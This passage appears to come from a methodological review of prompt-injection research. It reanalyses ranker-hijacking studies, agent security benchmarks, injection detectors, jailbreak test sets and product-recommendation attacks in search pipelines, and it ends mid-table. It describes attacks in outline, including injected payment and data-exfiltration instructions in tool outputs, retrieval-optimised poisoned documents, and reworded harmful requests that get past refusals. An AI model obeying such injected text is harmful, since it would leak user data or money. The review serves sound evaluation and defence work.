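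Average length can also be misleading. About a fifth of the labelled arguments in Touché have fewer than 20 words in the body, so an injection would make up roughly two-thirds or more of their text, not counting the title. Researchers could compare success rates on short and long arguments within Touché. This would keep the subject and grading scale the same, although very short arguments also tend to be worse. A cleaner test would shorten or lengthen the same documents. *Illusions of Relevance* includes a related test of how the balance between relevant and non-relevant text affects the success of a different attack.

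The evidence about relevance grades is weaker. Yin and colleagues use them to explain why SciFact had lower success rates than Touché despite its shorter documents. SciFact records only whether a document is relevant, so a set of four candidates varies less in relevance than a set drawn from several grades. But it isn't clear why less variety should make an attack harder, since close candidates should be easier to reorder than distant ones.

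The explanation also rests on a single pair of collections that differ in many other ways. Yin and colleagues treat TREC-COVID and Touché as having the same kind of grading and attribute the difference in success rates to length, but the code lists four grades for TREC-COVID and six for Touché.

### Why more successful attacks can do less damage

The attacks succeeded more often on DBpedia than on the 2019 TREC passages but reduced ranking quality less. Yin and colleagues measured this reduction using setwise ranking, with the injection added to every candidate graded 0. On the TREC passages, average nDCG@10 across 15 models fell from 0.658 to 0.295. BM25 alone scores 0.506, so reranking under attack was on average worse than not reranking.

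Yin and colleagues attribute the smaller loss on DBpedia to stronger models losing more under attack. That is a difference between models, so it doesn't explain a difference between datasets. A simpler possibility is that the clean scores on DBpedia were lower, which left less room for them to fall. A clean score of 0.72 can fall by 0.57 to 0.15, but a clean score of 0.40 can't fall by more than 0.40. The number of candidates graded 0 also matters, because the researchers attacked only those candidates.

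Starting scores also affect the comparison between models. When objective hijacking came at the end of the passage, Qwen3-0.6B fell from 0.550 to 0.148, and Qwen3-14B fell from 0.746 to 0.140. The larger model lost about 0.20 more, but nearly all of that difference came from its higher starting score, so it is weak evidence that the larger model was easier to manipulate.

### Models that resisted and models that could not answer

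Flan-T5, an older family of Google models, provides some of the best evidence that the passages alone don't cause the high success rates. In pairwise ranking of the same 2019 passages, objective hijacking changed the choice of the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 model in 4.4% of trials, compared with 99.6% for Qwen3-1.7B.

Flan-T5 is also a competent ranker. This version scored 0.695 in nDCG@10 without an attack and between 0.691 and 0.714 with one. Ranking quality matters because text hidden in documents can't change a model's answers much if those answers hardly depend on the documents. Gemma-3-1B, the smallest Gemma model, also appears fairly resistant, with attack success rates of 16% and 4% for the two attacks in pairwise ranking. But without an attack it scored only 0.233 in nDCG@10, less than half of BM25's score, and Yin and colleagues report that it failed to produce valid output.

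Neither version of Flan-T5 could write a list in the required format, with or without an attack, so its reported attack success rate of 0% in listwise ranking is not evidence of resistance. Yin and colleagues suspect that the prompt does not suit the model, because earlier researchers had to write special listwise prompts for models of this type.

They leave these zeros out of Flan-T5's average success rates (3.2% and 3.3% for the two versions) but include listwise trials in the averages for other models, so the averages cover different conditions. Qwen3-0.6B's reported average is 50%, but it rises to 70% if we count only pairwise and setwise ranking. The paper's comparison therefore understates the gap between Flan-T5 and Qwen3-0.6B.

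Yin and colleagues attribute Flan-T5's resistance to its encoder-decoder design, in which one part processes the whole input and another generates the answer. The other models they tested have a single part that processes text from left to right. But Flan-T5 also differs from those models in age and training, and testing two sizes of one model family is not enough to separate these causes. A model trained less heavily to follow instructions might ignore an injection regardless of its design.

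The models in the study, mainly Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4.1-mini and Flan-T5, all date from 2025 or earlier. No one appears to have published a rerun of these ranking attacks on models released in 2026, so the success rates may not apply to current models. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) instead examines whether injected text survives the search stages that come before a language model writes an answer.

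### Safety test sets that agreed with one another

Datasets that share a flaw, as SNLI and MultiNLI did, can give similar results that are all misleading. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, describe an example from safety testing. AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT are collections of harmful requests that researchers use to check whether a model refuses. Averaged over ten models, attacks based on the original requests succeeded in 3.9% of cases on AdvBench, 10.6% on HarmBench and 3.5% on StrongREJECT. Anyone who relied on agreement across these datasets would have concluded that the models were safe.

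But many of the requests contain words that make the harmful purpose obvious. Golchin and Wetter argue that real attackers rarely use such words. When the researchers removed them, models that had refused nearly all the requests complied with most of them. The models seem to have reacted largely to the wording, and the agreement across the three collections did not expose the problem because all three contained it. In this case, the artifact made models look more robust than they were.

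The requests within each collection are also very similar to one another. Golchin and Wetter compared every pair of requests using a similarity score, where 1 means identical. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests had a near-copy at a threshold of 0.95, and more than 11% had an almost exact copy at 0.99. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of the requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% in a sample of the same size from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench was less repetitive, with 16% of its requests having a near-copy at the same threshold, compared with 3.5% in a matching GSM8K sample. A model that refuses one request will probably refuse its near-copies, so a refusal rate over AdvBench's 520 requests is based on far fewer than 520 independent tests.

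The three collections were not independent of one another either. Golchin and Wetter list StrongREJECT among the datasets derived from AdvBench and HarmBench, so adding it as a third test would partly repeat the first two.

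## Agent benchmarks that counted their own setup as attack success

An injection against a ranker can only change the order of documents. AI agents are language models that can call software tools, so an injection against an agent might lead it to send an email, move money or delete files. These attacks are also harder to score because an agent may make many tool calls in one run, and the researcher has to decide which calls show that it followed the attacker's instructions.

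### How the tests work

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, set out to test defences on four agent benchmarks and found serious faults in the benchmarks. One benchmark, AgentDojo, has 949 security tests in simulated banking, travel, office and Slack (workplace chat) settings. In one banking test, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file. The agent calls a tool to open the file, and the returned text includes an injected instruction to send a small payment to the attacker's account. The agent then chooses its next tool call and continues until it considers the task finished.

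The attacker in these tests can influence the agent only by controlling some of the text that the agent's tools return. Researchers usually report how often the agent completes the user's task without an attack, how often it completes the task during an attack, and how often the attack succeeds. They need all three figures because an agent asked to pay a bill might pay both the bill and the attacker, or neither.

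### The tools that Agent Security Bench added

Agent Security Bench (ASB) has 400 tests, in which the agent must write a plan of at least two stages before it acts. For each stage, the agent selects tools from a list that includes one of the attacker's. In one test, the user asked about the risks and returns of investing in a new sector. The agent planned to use a market data tool and then a portfolio tool, and did not select the attacker's tool, which applies for loans.

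ASB's software then rewrote the plan so that both stages listed all three tools. If the agent called the loan tool, ASB recorded a successful attack. But an attacker who controls only the text that tools return could not have edited the agent's plan, so the added tool is a protocol artifact when the claim is about this kind of attacker.

When Bhagwatkar and colleagues stopped adding the tool and let the agent choose freely, the attack success rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o without a defence fell from 67.50% to 9.25%, a drop of about 58 percentage points. They reported a fall from 73.58%, but that figure is for GPT-4o with a defence that puts markers around tool outputs.

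The drop was also much smaller for the other two models. The table shows their attack success rates in percent. The last two columns are for runs with the Sanitizer, a language model that removes suspected injections from tool outputs before the agent reads them.

| Model | Tool added to plan | Agent chooses | Tool added, Sanitizer on | Agent chooses, Sanitizer on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.50 | 9.25 | 16.33 | 2.58 |
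| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.58 | 52.92 | 9.42 | 7.25 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.92 | 10.75 | 4.83 | 3.00 |

### Whether the correction also made the attack easier to resist

Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that most of the original success came from ASB's control over the agent's choices rather than any vulnerability in the agent. This can't be the whole explanation, even for GPT-4o. With the Sanitizer on, ASB still added the attacker's tool to the plan, but GPT-4o's attack success rate was only 16.33%, so adding the tool was not enough to make GPT-4o call it most of the time. The high rate also required the injected text.

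The order of events may explain why. The agent writes its plan before it reads any tool output, so it has already selected its tools when the injection arrives. If the agent can't change that selection later, a model might be willing to obey the injection but have no way to call the attacker's tool. The published description doesn't specify whether the agent can change its selection.

Llama's results fit this explanation. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that Llama tends to select every available tool, so it would usually have had the attacker's tool even when ASB did not add it. After the correction, the attack success rate for Llama fell by only about 10 points, to 52.92%. The Sanitizer reduced that rate to 7.25%, so indiscriminate tool calling does not fully explain it.

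The correction therefore probably removed both an artifact and a real opportunity for attack. The 9.25% is a reasonable estimate of the risk to an agent that commits to its tools before reading outside text, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4o would ignore an injection when the attacker's tool is available. To separate the two effects, researchers could make the attacker's tool available at every stage without writing it into the plan. They should also run the test without any injected text, because the Sanitizer may miss some injections or remove other useful text.

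ASB's measure of task completion also has problems. Its tools return the same text for any input, and the scoring checks only whether the agent called the expected tools, in any order. An agent that calls every tool gets a full score, and Llama scored 100% without an attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also write that any call to the attacker's tool reduces the task score to zero. That rule can't have applied to their results, in which Llama completed 96% of tasks while the attacker succeeded in 63%.

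### AgentDojo's missing bill

AgentDojo's faults affected task completion rather than attack success. In the bill test, the injection replaced the list of charges and the payment details, so the agent could not have paid the bill even if it had ignored the attacker. The benchmark still counted the unpaid bill as harm caused by the attack.

Some scoring rules were also too strict. One Slack test asks the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague, Alice. AgentDojo checked that Alice had received exactly one new message. If the agent sent her the summary and also obeyed an injected instruction to send her a link, she received two messages and AgentDojo counted the task as a failure.

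Bhagwatkar and colleagues moved the injections so that they no longer overwrote information the agent needed, and changed the scoring to check what the agent had achieved. GPT-4o's task completion during attacks rose from 60.87% to 72.19%, while its completion without an attack hardly changed (83.02% before and 81.97% after). The apparent drop in completion due to attacks therefore shrank from 22 points to 10, so more than half of the original drop had come from the benchmark itself.

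The attack success rate barely changed, from 34.22% before the repair to 34.32% after it. Unlike the change to ASB, this repair corrected one measurement without making the attack harder to carry out.

Repairing the benchmark nearly eliminated the Sanitizer's advantage in task completion for GPT-4o. On the original version, the model's completion rate during attacks was 7 percentage points higher with the Sanitizer than without it. On the repaired version, the difference was less than half a point. Blocking an attack also prevents the extra messages that the old rules penalised, which may explain some of the original advantage. The Sanitizer still reduced attack success to almost zero on both versions.

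The new scoring may be too lenient in places. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' transcript of the Alice test, the agent sends Alice only the attacker's link and gives the summary to the user. They report that the repaired benchmark counts the task as completed, although Alice never received the summary.

### Scoring the same runs twice

Correcting ASB required new runs, so the agents' behaviour changed along with the test. Shaw (2026) avoided this in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* by scoring the same recorded runs under two rules. The original rule, from a benchmark that Shaw doesn't name, counted an attack as successful if the agent called a tool that the attacker wanted it to use. Shaw's rule also checked the details of each call, such as the address the agent sent an email to. Of the 258 attacks, 21.7% succeeded under the original rule and 1.2% under Shaw's.

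In one of Shaw's examples, a user asks the agent to confirm that each company on a checklist is in a database. A hidden comment in the checklist asks the agent to look up the companies' bank details and email them to the attacker. Both requests require a database search, so the original rule could count an agent as hijacked for doing only what the user asked. It misclassified 53 runs, recording 56 successful attacks where Shaw's rule found 3. Only the scoring changed, so the whole 20.5-point difference is a scoring artifact.

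Shaw's rule can miss partial obedience. In the checklist example, an agent that looked up the bank details but never emailed them would not count as hijacked. The 1.2% also includes runs with defences. The 258 runs come from testing each of 43 attacks on six combinations of model and defence, and all three successes were against OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra. Without a defence, 1 of the 43 attacks on that model succeeded (2.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4% to 12.1%).

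### Attacks that never arrived

The benchmark Shaw audited also failed to deliver most of its attacks. Its software planted an attack text only if a written description of the location exactly matched one of four phrases. The descriptions for 39 of the 43 attacks did not match, so the software planted nothing, gave no warning and still counted the run as an attack trial. The agent instead saw the default files and emails, which contained one simple attack text.

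Failing to deliver an attack would normally lower its success rate. Here, the faulty scoring rule recorded a success whenever the user's task required one of the attacker's tools, so the failure could go unnoticed.

The benchmark's published attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 62.8%. In Shaw's corrected test, none of the 43 attacks succeeded. Shaw confirmed that the model had opened the material containing the injection in 41 of the 43 runs, and that it could use tools in ten simple tasks. The low rate is therefore not due to the model failing to encounter the attacks or being unable to use tools.

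But this comparison is harder to interpret than the one between scoring rules, because the attacks also differed. The old test mostly repeated one crude text, while the new one used subtler instructions with several steps. The crude text may have worked better on this model. Shaw accepts that the result doesn't show the model is safe. Zero successes in 43 trials is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 8%.

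Shaw's replacement software refuses to start a test in any of these cases:

- The place chosen for the injection does not exist.
- The user's task would not lead the agent to read that place.
- The agent could not complete the user's task with the files provided.
- The attacker's goal names a tool or database column that does not exist.

It also saves every tool call, so other researchers can rescore the runs. Researchers still need to check these records, because an agent may fail to open a file its task requires.

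A separate test of basic ability is also useful. Qwen2.5-coder 7B failed all ten simple tasks, so Shaw describes its security as unmeasurable. That description would also fit Flan-T5's listwise results.

Shaw's evidence comes from one unnamed benchmark and a small five-tool replacement, so it shows how large these errors can be but not how common they are.

### Three corrections to a detector test

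Similar errors can affect tests of injection detectors, which scan text before an agent or another application reads it. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) describes three such errors that had to be corrected during the study.

Biswas first tested injected instructions on their own, although in practice a detector has to find them inside a document. Biswas then trained a detector on ordinary prompts, but it flagged nearly every document from an unfamiliar source, whether or not the document contained an attack. It had learned to recognise the type of text instead of the injection. The attack set also included harmless requests, such as one to recommend a book, and the scoring counted these as missed attacks when a detector let them through.

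A substantial weakness remained after the artifacts were removed. Three publicly released detectors still missed 69%, 69% and 97% of the injections meant to change what a model did, for example by making it answer in code.

The study's main measure did little to reveal the errors. It records how confident a detector was, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the attacks it missed were harmless. The value was about 0.99 both with the isolated instructions and with the harmless requests included, and 0.99 to 1.00 in the final version. It was high partly because of how the measure is defined. A detector misses an attack only when its attack score is below a threshold, and the thresholds were so low (0.004 to 0.028) that the value could never be less than 0.97. Biswas acknowledges this and reports that most missed attacks scored well below the threshold.

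Biswas also confirmed that the detectors' 512-token limit had not cut off any injections, but the combined documents and instructions had a median length of 19 tokens, which is surprisingly short for an email or table with an instruction added. The final test may therefore provide little evidence about injections in long documents.

### Two ways of scoring INFUSE

Checking the details of a tool call helps when the attacker wants one specific action, but success is harder to define when an agent can run any command. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 software tasks with 56 kinds of attack and scored each run in two ways. GPT-4o-mini read the record of the run and judged whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions or decisions. Fixed checks looked for concrete evidence, such as a stolen file or a changed password. Without defences, the average attack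 success rate was 19.6% by the model judge and 15.4% by the fixed checks.

The 4-point gap understates how often the two methods disagree. Across 40,625 runs, including some with defences, both methods found a success in 5,206, only the judge in 3,367, and only the fixed checks in 1,022. The success rate is 12.8% if both methods must agree and 23.6% if either is enough.

Nguyen and colleagues examined 50 of the disagreements. When only the judge counted an attack as successful, the agent had usually started to follow the injection but not finished. When only the checks counted a success, the agent had usually taken an ordinary step that happened to match the evidence they looked for, like the legitimate database searches in Shaw's study.

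The choice of method can also change which model looks safer. The attack success rate was 12.6% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for the older GPT-3.5-Turbo according to the judge, but 19.6% and 7.5% according to the checks.

In a sample of 219 runs, human reviewers thought the agent had complied in 60, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, missed 24 of those. A majority vote among three models agreed with the reviewers much more closely. The sample deliberately included many disputed runs, so the judge's usual error rate may be lower. On a broader sample of 2,996 runs, the majority vote found slightly fewer successes than GPT-4o-mini alone (17.6% compared with 19.5%), so there is no clear evidence that the overall success rate of 19.6% is too low.

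Some results also depend on how the researchers ran the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate according to the judge, at 3.2%, but a spending limit had ended its runs early, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence of robustness. They also repeated 456 successful combinations of task and attack in two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, keeping the model the same, and only 102 succeeded again. Some of that drop may be due to chance, and repeating the attacks in the original software would show how much.

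### Stronger attacks and a public competition

Fixed attack texts can make agents look safer than they are. On AgentDojo's Slack tests, Bhagwatkar and colleagues first tried a standard attack, then disguised versions, then had a language model rewrite the failed attacks using feedback from the defence. The standard attack never succeeded against the Sanitizer, but the full sequence succeeded in 30% of cases. Against PromptArmor, the filter that Vo and colleagues tested with relevance judges, the success rate rose from 8% to 75.5%.

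People can adapt their attacks too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a full account of the public competition that CAISI summarised. Success rates across the 13 models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The main faults in ASB and in Shaw's audited benchmark are unlikely to explain these successes, because the organisers delivered and scored the attacks more carefully. They placed every attack text directly in the material given to the model, and the model chose its own actions. In 39 of the 41 scenarios, software checked whether the model had taken the harmful action. For an attack to count in most scenarios, a language model also had to judge that the agent's final answer hid the attack from the user.

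The published success rates are low partly because they are percentages of all attempts, including many drafts that participants tried and abandoned. Participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

Requiring concealment lowers the rates further. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but met the other conditions, such as hiding the attack, in only about half of those. For Claude Opus 4.5, the published rate of 0.5% implies it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts.

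A low success rate per attempt can still leave a considerable risk, because an attacker can keep trying. Participants eventually succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the final results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The competition made attacks easier than normal in other ways too. Participants could see the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The organisers also asked companies to turn off their additional filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as estimates of how often real attacks succeed. Participants also spread their effort unevenly, so small differences between models may not be meaningful.

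Chance probably explains some of the successes, but not most of them. When the organisers reran a selection of successful attacks on the same models, many failed the second time, but at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, which were among the hardest to attack. The 13 models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more resistant. The organisers later tested Gemini 3 Pro, which followed 16% of the selected attacks from all models, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

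## Product recommendation attacks rerun through the whole search pipeline

The benchmark that Shaw audited failed to deliver most of its attacks. Studies of product recommendation had nearly the opposite problem, because they gave every attack directly to the model. In a real shop, the search system has to find a product before a language model can recommend it, and text that an attacker adds to the listing can change whether the search system finds it.

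*Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026), by the same team as the ranker replication, put the altered listings back into the search index and reran the whole search. One attack's success rate fell from over 40% to under 20%, while another's rose slightly.

### Attacks that began after the search

Shopping assistants of this kind use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system finds documents and a language model, the generator, writes an answer from them. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, took the top ten results of Amazon searches, added text to the last product and gave all ten to a language model. The best version of their attack, CORE, moved the last product to first place in an average of 80.3% of trials across four commercial models. Without the attack, the product had almost no chance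 of rising, because the models largely kept the search engine's order. This makes it more important that the test did not rerun the search with the added text, since an edit that lowers a product in the search results could make the attack much less effective.

In an earlier study, *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) explicitly assume that the attacked page is among those retrieved, and offer preliminary evidence that their added text hardly changes a page's numerical representation. They also tested an online model from the search company Perplexity, and the promoted products rose by almost three places on average. But they gave the model links to the pages, so the search engine didn't have to find them.

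### How the researchers restored the search

The new study uses Amazon product-search data in which people have labelled products as exact matches, substitutes, complements or irrelevant. The researchers drew 200 queries for BM25 and 200 for a dense retriever, with 55 queries in both sets. In their pipeline, the retriever passes ten products to a reranker, which passes five to a generator, which recommends three. Qwen3-8B is both the listwise reranker and the generator.

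For each query, the researchers separately attacked the products that the reranker had placed sixth and tenth in a clean run. Neither would normally reach the generator, so the pipeline would not have recommended either without some change.

They tried seven attacks. The fixed-instruction attack, Qian and colleagues' criteria hijacking, adds the same wording to every listing. Pfrommer and colleagues' attack (TAP) and two versions of CORE have a language model write persuasive text and revise it according to the results. RAF, SRP and STS use the target model's gradient to search for effective strings of text.

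The frozen-list test changes the product's text but keeps the same ten candidates. The end-to-end test puts the changed text into the index and searches again. In both tests, the reranker then reorders the ten candidates and passes five of them on, so the difference between the results measures the effect of the new search, not of adding a reranker.

### The fixed-instruction attack, stage by stage

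The table shows how far the attacked products got when they started in tenth place, as a percentage of 200 products.

| Stage reached | BM25, frozen list | BM25, end to end | Dense, frozen list | Dense, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever's top ten | 100.0 | 50.5 | 100.0 | 68.0 |
| Generator's five products | 65.0 | 15.5 | 73.5 | 25.5 |
| Final three recommendations | 41.0 | 12.0 | 46.0 | 17.5 |

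With BM25, 101 of the 200 products survived the new search, 31 of those reached the generator, and it recommended 24. We can write the success rate as a product of three steps:

$$P(\text{recommended}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{in top five} \mid \text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{recommended} \mid \text{in top five})$$

Multiplying the rates for the three stages gives an attack success rate of 0.12 through the whole pipeline (0.505 × 0.307 × 0.774), compared with 0.41 on the frozen list (1 × 0.65 × 0.631). When an attacked product reached the generator, the generator was at least as likely to recommend it in the full pipeline as it was with the frozen list, so the drop in success came from the earlier stages.

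Products dropping out of the search explain only part of the loss. If the 101 remaining products had done as well as those on the frozen list, the generator would have recommended about 41 of them instead of 24. One likely reason for the rest of the loss is that the frozen list kept the attacked product in tenth place, while a new search can put it anywhere among the ten. Injections worked better near the end of the reranker's input. When the researchers moved the same products from tenth to sixth place, the share that the reranker put in its top three fell from 66% to 31%.

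The researchers conclude that earlier procedures substantially overstated how well these attacks work. For this attack, whether that holds depends on which results are compared. When the researchers skipped the reranker and gave all ten products straight to the generator, with the attacked one last, the attack succeeded in 11.0% of cases, averaged over the two retrievers, which is below the end-to-end average of 14.8%. The high frozen-list rate came largely from the reranker, the kind of model that Qian and colleagues designed the attack to manipulate.

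### Why the added instructions hurt retrieval

The researchers' explanation is that the instructions dilute the listing. BM25 gives a document less credit for a query word if the document is long. Apart from the weight for rarity, a word that occurs $f$ times in a document of length $L$ contributes

$$\frac{f(k_1+1)}{f+k_1\left(1-b+b\,L/\bar{L}\right)}$$

where $\bar{L}$ is the average length, and $k_1$ and $b$ are settings, often 1.2 and 0.75. Suppose a listing of average length, 70 words, contains each query word once. Each word then contributes 1. If an attacker adds 35 words of instructions that contain none of the query words, each contribution falls to 0.83, and competing products can overtake the listing.

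With a dense retriever, instructions that have nothing to do with the product can move the listing's numerical representation away from the query.

The content of the added text matters as well as its length. The examples that guide CORE's writing run to several paragraphs, yet at least 89.5% of CORE's listings stayed in the retriever's top ten, because the added text is about the product and the query. A placebo injection of the same length as the fixed instructions would show how much of the instructions' loss comes from length alone.

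The size of the loss also depends on the cutoff. LLM rankers usually receive 100 candidates, but the one behind the 12.0% result received only ten. With BM25, the average final rank of the 200 attacked products was 10.94. The paper's appendix suggests that this average uses the retriever's rank for products that dropped out of the shortlist. If so, we can estimate from the number of products that rose, stayed or dropped out that the 99 lost products ranked about 14th or 15th on average. A shortlist of 100 would probably have kept most of them, and the reranker could then have promoted some.

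### One attack that grew stronger and three that were already weak

The next table gives success rates for all seven attacks, in percent, averaged over the two retrievers. "Direct" means the generator received all ten products without reranking.

| Attack | Tenth, direct | Tenth, frozen list | Tenth, end to end | Sixth, direct | Sixth, frozen list | Sixth, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
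| Fixed instruction | 11.0 | 43.5 | 14.8 | 27.2 | 45.3 | 29.0 |
| CORE, review style | 30.2 | 55.0 | 46.8 | 64.8 | 58.0 | 66.3 |
| CORE, reasoning style | 30.5 | 49.5 | 53.5 | 62.0 | 56.0 | 69.5 |
| TAP | 77.5 | 56.8 | 40.3 | 82.2 | 56.0 | 56.3 |
| SRP | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 11.5 | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| RAF | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 12.8 | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| STS | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 13.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

The reasoning-style version of CORE did better when the product had to be retrieved first. For products starting in tenth place, its success rate rose from 44.5% to 48.0% with BM25 and from 54.5% to 59.0% with the dense retriever. These gains are only seven and nine products, so chance could explain them. The evidence is stronger for products starting in sixth place, where the rate with the dense retriever rose from 55.0% to 75.5%. The researchers found that this version repeats the shopper's query several times,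 which helps it rank higher with both retrievers. The advantage may be smaller in practice, because an attacker has to guess how shoppers will word their queries.

The seven attacks' average success rate fell from 30.0% to 22.7% for products that started tenth, but hardly changed for those that started sixth (32.9% and 33.1%). A frozen list can overstate or understate an attack's success, depending on the attack and the product's starting position.

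The gradient-based attacks succeeded in at most 2.5% of cases even on the frozen list, so listings dropping out of the search can't be why they failed. The paper nevertheless describes the attacks as collapsing before they reach the generator, and about a quarter of these listings did drop out when they started in tenth place. The attacks may suit this model or these products badly, and the researchers gave STS half as many search steps as its original study did. The low success rates are weak evidence that Qwen3-8B resists gradient-based attacks in general, but they do suggest that adding a short piece of text is not enough by itself to get a product recommended.

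We also can't attribute the gap between CORE's published 80.3% and these results to retrieval, because CORE succeeded in only about half of cases even on the frozen list. That test was more lenient, since the researchers counted any of three recommendations as a success and Jin and colleagues' figure counts only first place. The models and products also differed.

### Why more datasets would not have exposed the problem

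The inflated rate for the fixed-instruction attack is a protocol artifact if the claim is about a working search system. Both tests used the same product data and scoring. The rates differed because one test guaranteed that the altered listing would be retrieved, even though its new text made retrieval less likely.

Repeating the frozen-list test on hotels, recipes or medical papers would still have guaranteed 100% retrieval on every dataset. As in the ranker replication, the success rates could have agreed closely even if they were all too high.

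The two query sets in this study show how this can happen. Across the seven attacks, the frozen-list rates for tenth-place products correlate at 0.99 between the BM25 and dense sets. For the fixed-instruction attack, both frozen-list rates were too high, by 29.0 points with BM25 and 28.5 with the dense retriever. The sets are not independent, because they share some queries and draw on the same products, but the same reasoning would apply to independent datasets.

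Trying more attacks on the frozen list would not have revealed the error either. With BM25, the fixed-instruction attack looked almost as effective on the frozen list as reasoning-style CORE (41.0% and 44.5%), but CORE succeeded four times as often end to end. The ranker experiments by Qian and colleagues and by Yin and colleagues also started from documents the researchers had already selected, so their agreement across test sets does not show whether a retriever would return injected documents.

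### A model that can be steered and a system that can be attacked

The end-to-end results do little to weaken the claim that text can steer a language model. With BM25, 81 of the 200 TAP listings that started tenth reached the generator, and it recommended 79 of them. TAP's overall success rate was 39.5% because most of its listings did not reach the generator. For whether Qwen3-8B can be manipulated by what it reads, 79 out of 81 is the more relevant figure. A frozen list is a reasonable way to study that question, and it removes differences in retrieval that would complicate comparisons between models.

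The 39.5% figure is closer to the risk a real shop faces, but it is still an estimate for one pipeline. All the products came from Amazon, and the researchers optimised the white-box attacks against Qwen3-8B, which was also the reranker and the generator. The listings contained only titles and bullet points. A real shop may also use ratings, sales and brand reputation, which are harder for an attacker to fake. On the other hand, a seller can alter many listings and keep revising them.

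Filters also affect the system's risk. Three publicly available detectors caught very few of the CORE listings. The researchers then trained one of them on examples of all seven attacks, and it recognised nearly all the attacked listings for new queries. They conclude that the attacks are easy to detect, but they tested the trained detector only on kinds of attack it had seen in training.

False alarms would also be a problem. About 3% of the trained detector's alarms were false when half of the listings contained attacks, and about 29% were false when about one in ten did. If the detector made errors at the same rate in a shop where one listing in a thousand contained an attack, more than 95% of its alarms would be false.

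### Attacks written to survive retrieval

None of the seven attacks was designed for all three stages. Other researchers have since built attacks for longer pipelines, and their results suggest that retrieval is not a reliable defence.

*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that plant five documents per question to make a question-answering system give a chosen wrong answer. On one dataset, a standard prompt injection succeeded in 67.2% of cases without a reranker and 2.4% with one. The reranker alone may not explain the whole drop, because the procedure also appends the target question to every candidate, which cancels the advantage of attack texts that copy the question. An attack adapted to the reranker succeeded in 72.2% of cases, or 63.0% if the attacker had no access to the reranker's internals. The adapted texts mislead the generator with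 plausible false passages rather than instructions.

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, found a similar pattern in systems that split documents into short pieces before searching them. Three existing attacks succeeded in 84 to 96% of cases with a retriever alone, but in only 12 to 37% after the researchers added splitting and reranking. Their own attack, optimised for both steps, succeeded in 89 to 96%. When they optimised it only for retrieval, it succeeded in 14% of cases against GPT-4o on one dataset.

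Chang, Bao and colleagues, in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, planted injections as separate documents in 11 search collections. This test is harder for the attacker than the Amazon one, where the attacker's listing is already fairly relevant. Unmodified, the injections never reached the top five results. After the researchers added a few words chosen by an automated search, they reached the top five for nearly every query on most collections.

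Later tests covered complete systems. In one, a user asked a simulated email assistant to summarize messages on a common topic, and a single planted email led GPT-4o to leak login credentials in more than 80% of trials. To choose the added words, the attacker needs to anticipate the query and have access to the model that turns text into numbers for the search. Words chosen for one such model often worked less well on another, so the near-perfect retrieval rates apply to an attacker who knows or correctly guesses which model the system uses.

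## Prompt sensitivity and self-preference retested with better controls

Two more apparent weaknesses affect rankings of language models: prompt sensitivity, where a model's score changes when someone rewords the request, and self-preference, where a model acting as a judge favours its own answers. Researchers have recently tried to find out how much of each effect came from the way earlier studies measured it.

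### Correct answers in the wrong format

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested four small open-weight models (from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They used three multiple-choice tests (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond) and three tests with free-form answers (NarrativeQA on stories, MATH on mathematics and SimpleQA on facts). For each test, they wrote 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions, option labels and answer formats but kept the questions the same.

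The researchers first scored the answers with conventional automatic rules. In multiple-choice tests, these rules compare the probabilities the model gives to the answer options, rather than reading a written answer. But one template asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that complies will begin with "I", so the probability of each option at the start of the reply may be a poor guide to its choice. For NarrativeQA, the software counts words shared with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" earns only half marks if the reference answer is "50 years".

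They then had Gemini 2.0 Flash read each answer and decide whether it matched the reference answer in meaning. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under the automatic rules ranged from 25%, no better than chance, to 90%. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points. With the model judge, it was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores. That can't be right, because 12 scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points. It is probably a slip for 1.7.)

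The models' ranking also became more stable. The table shows the average correlation between the rankings from each pair of templates, where 1 means the same order.

| Test | Automatic rules, four open models | Model judge, same four models | Model judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
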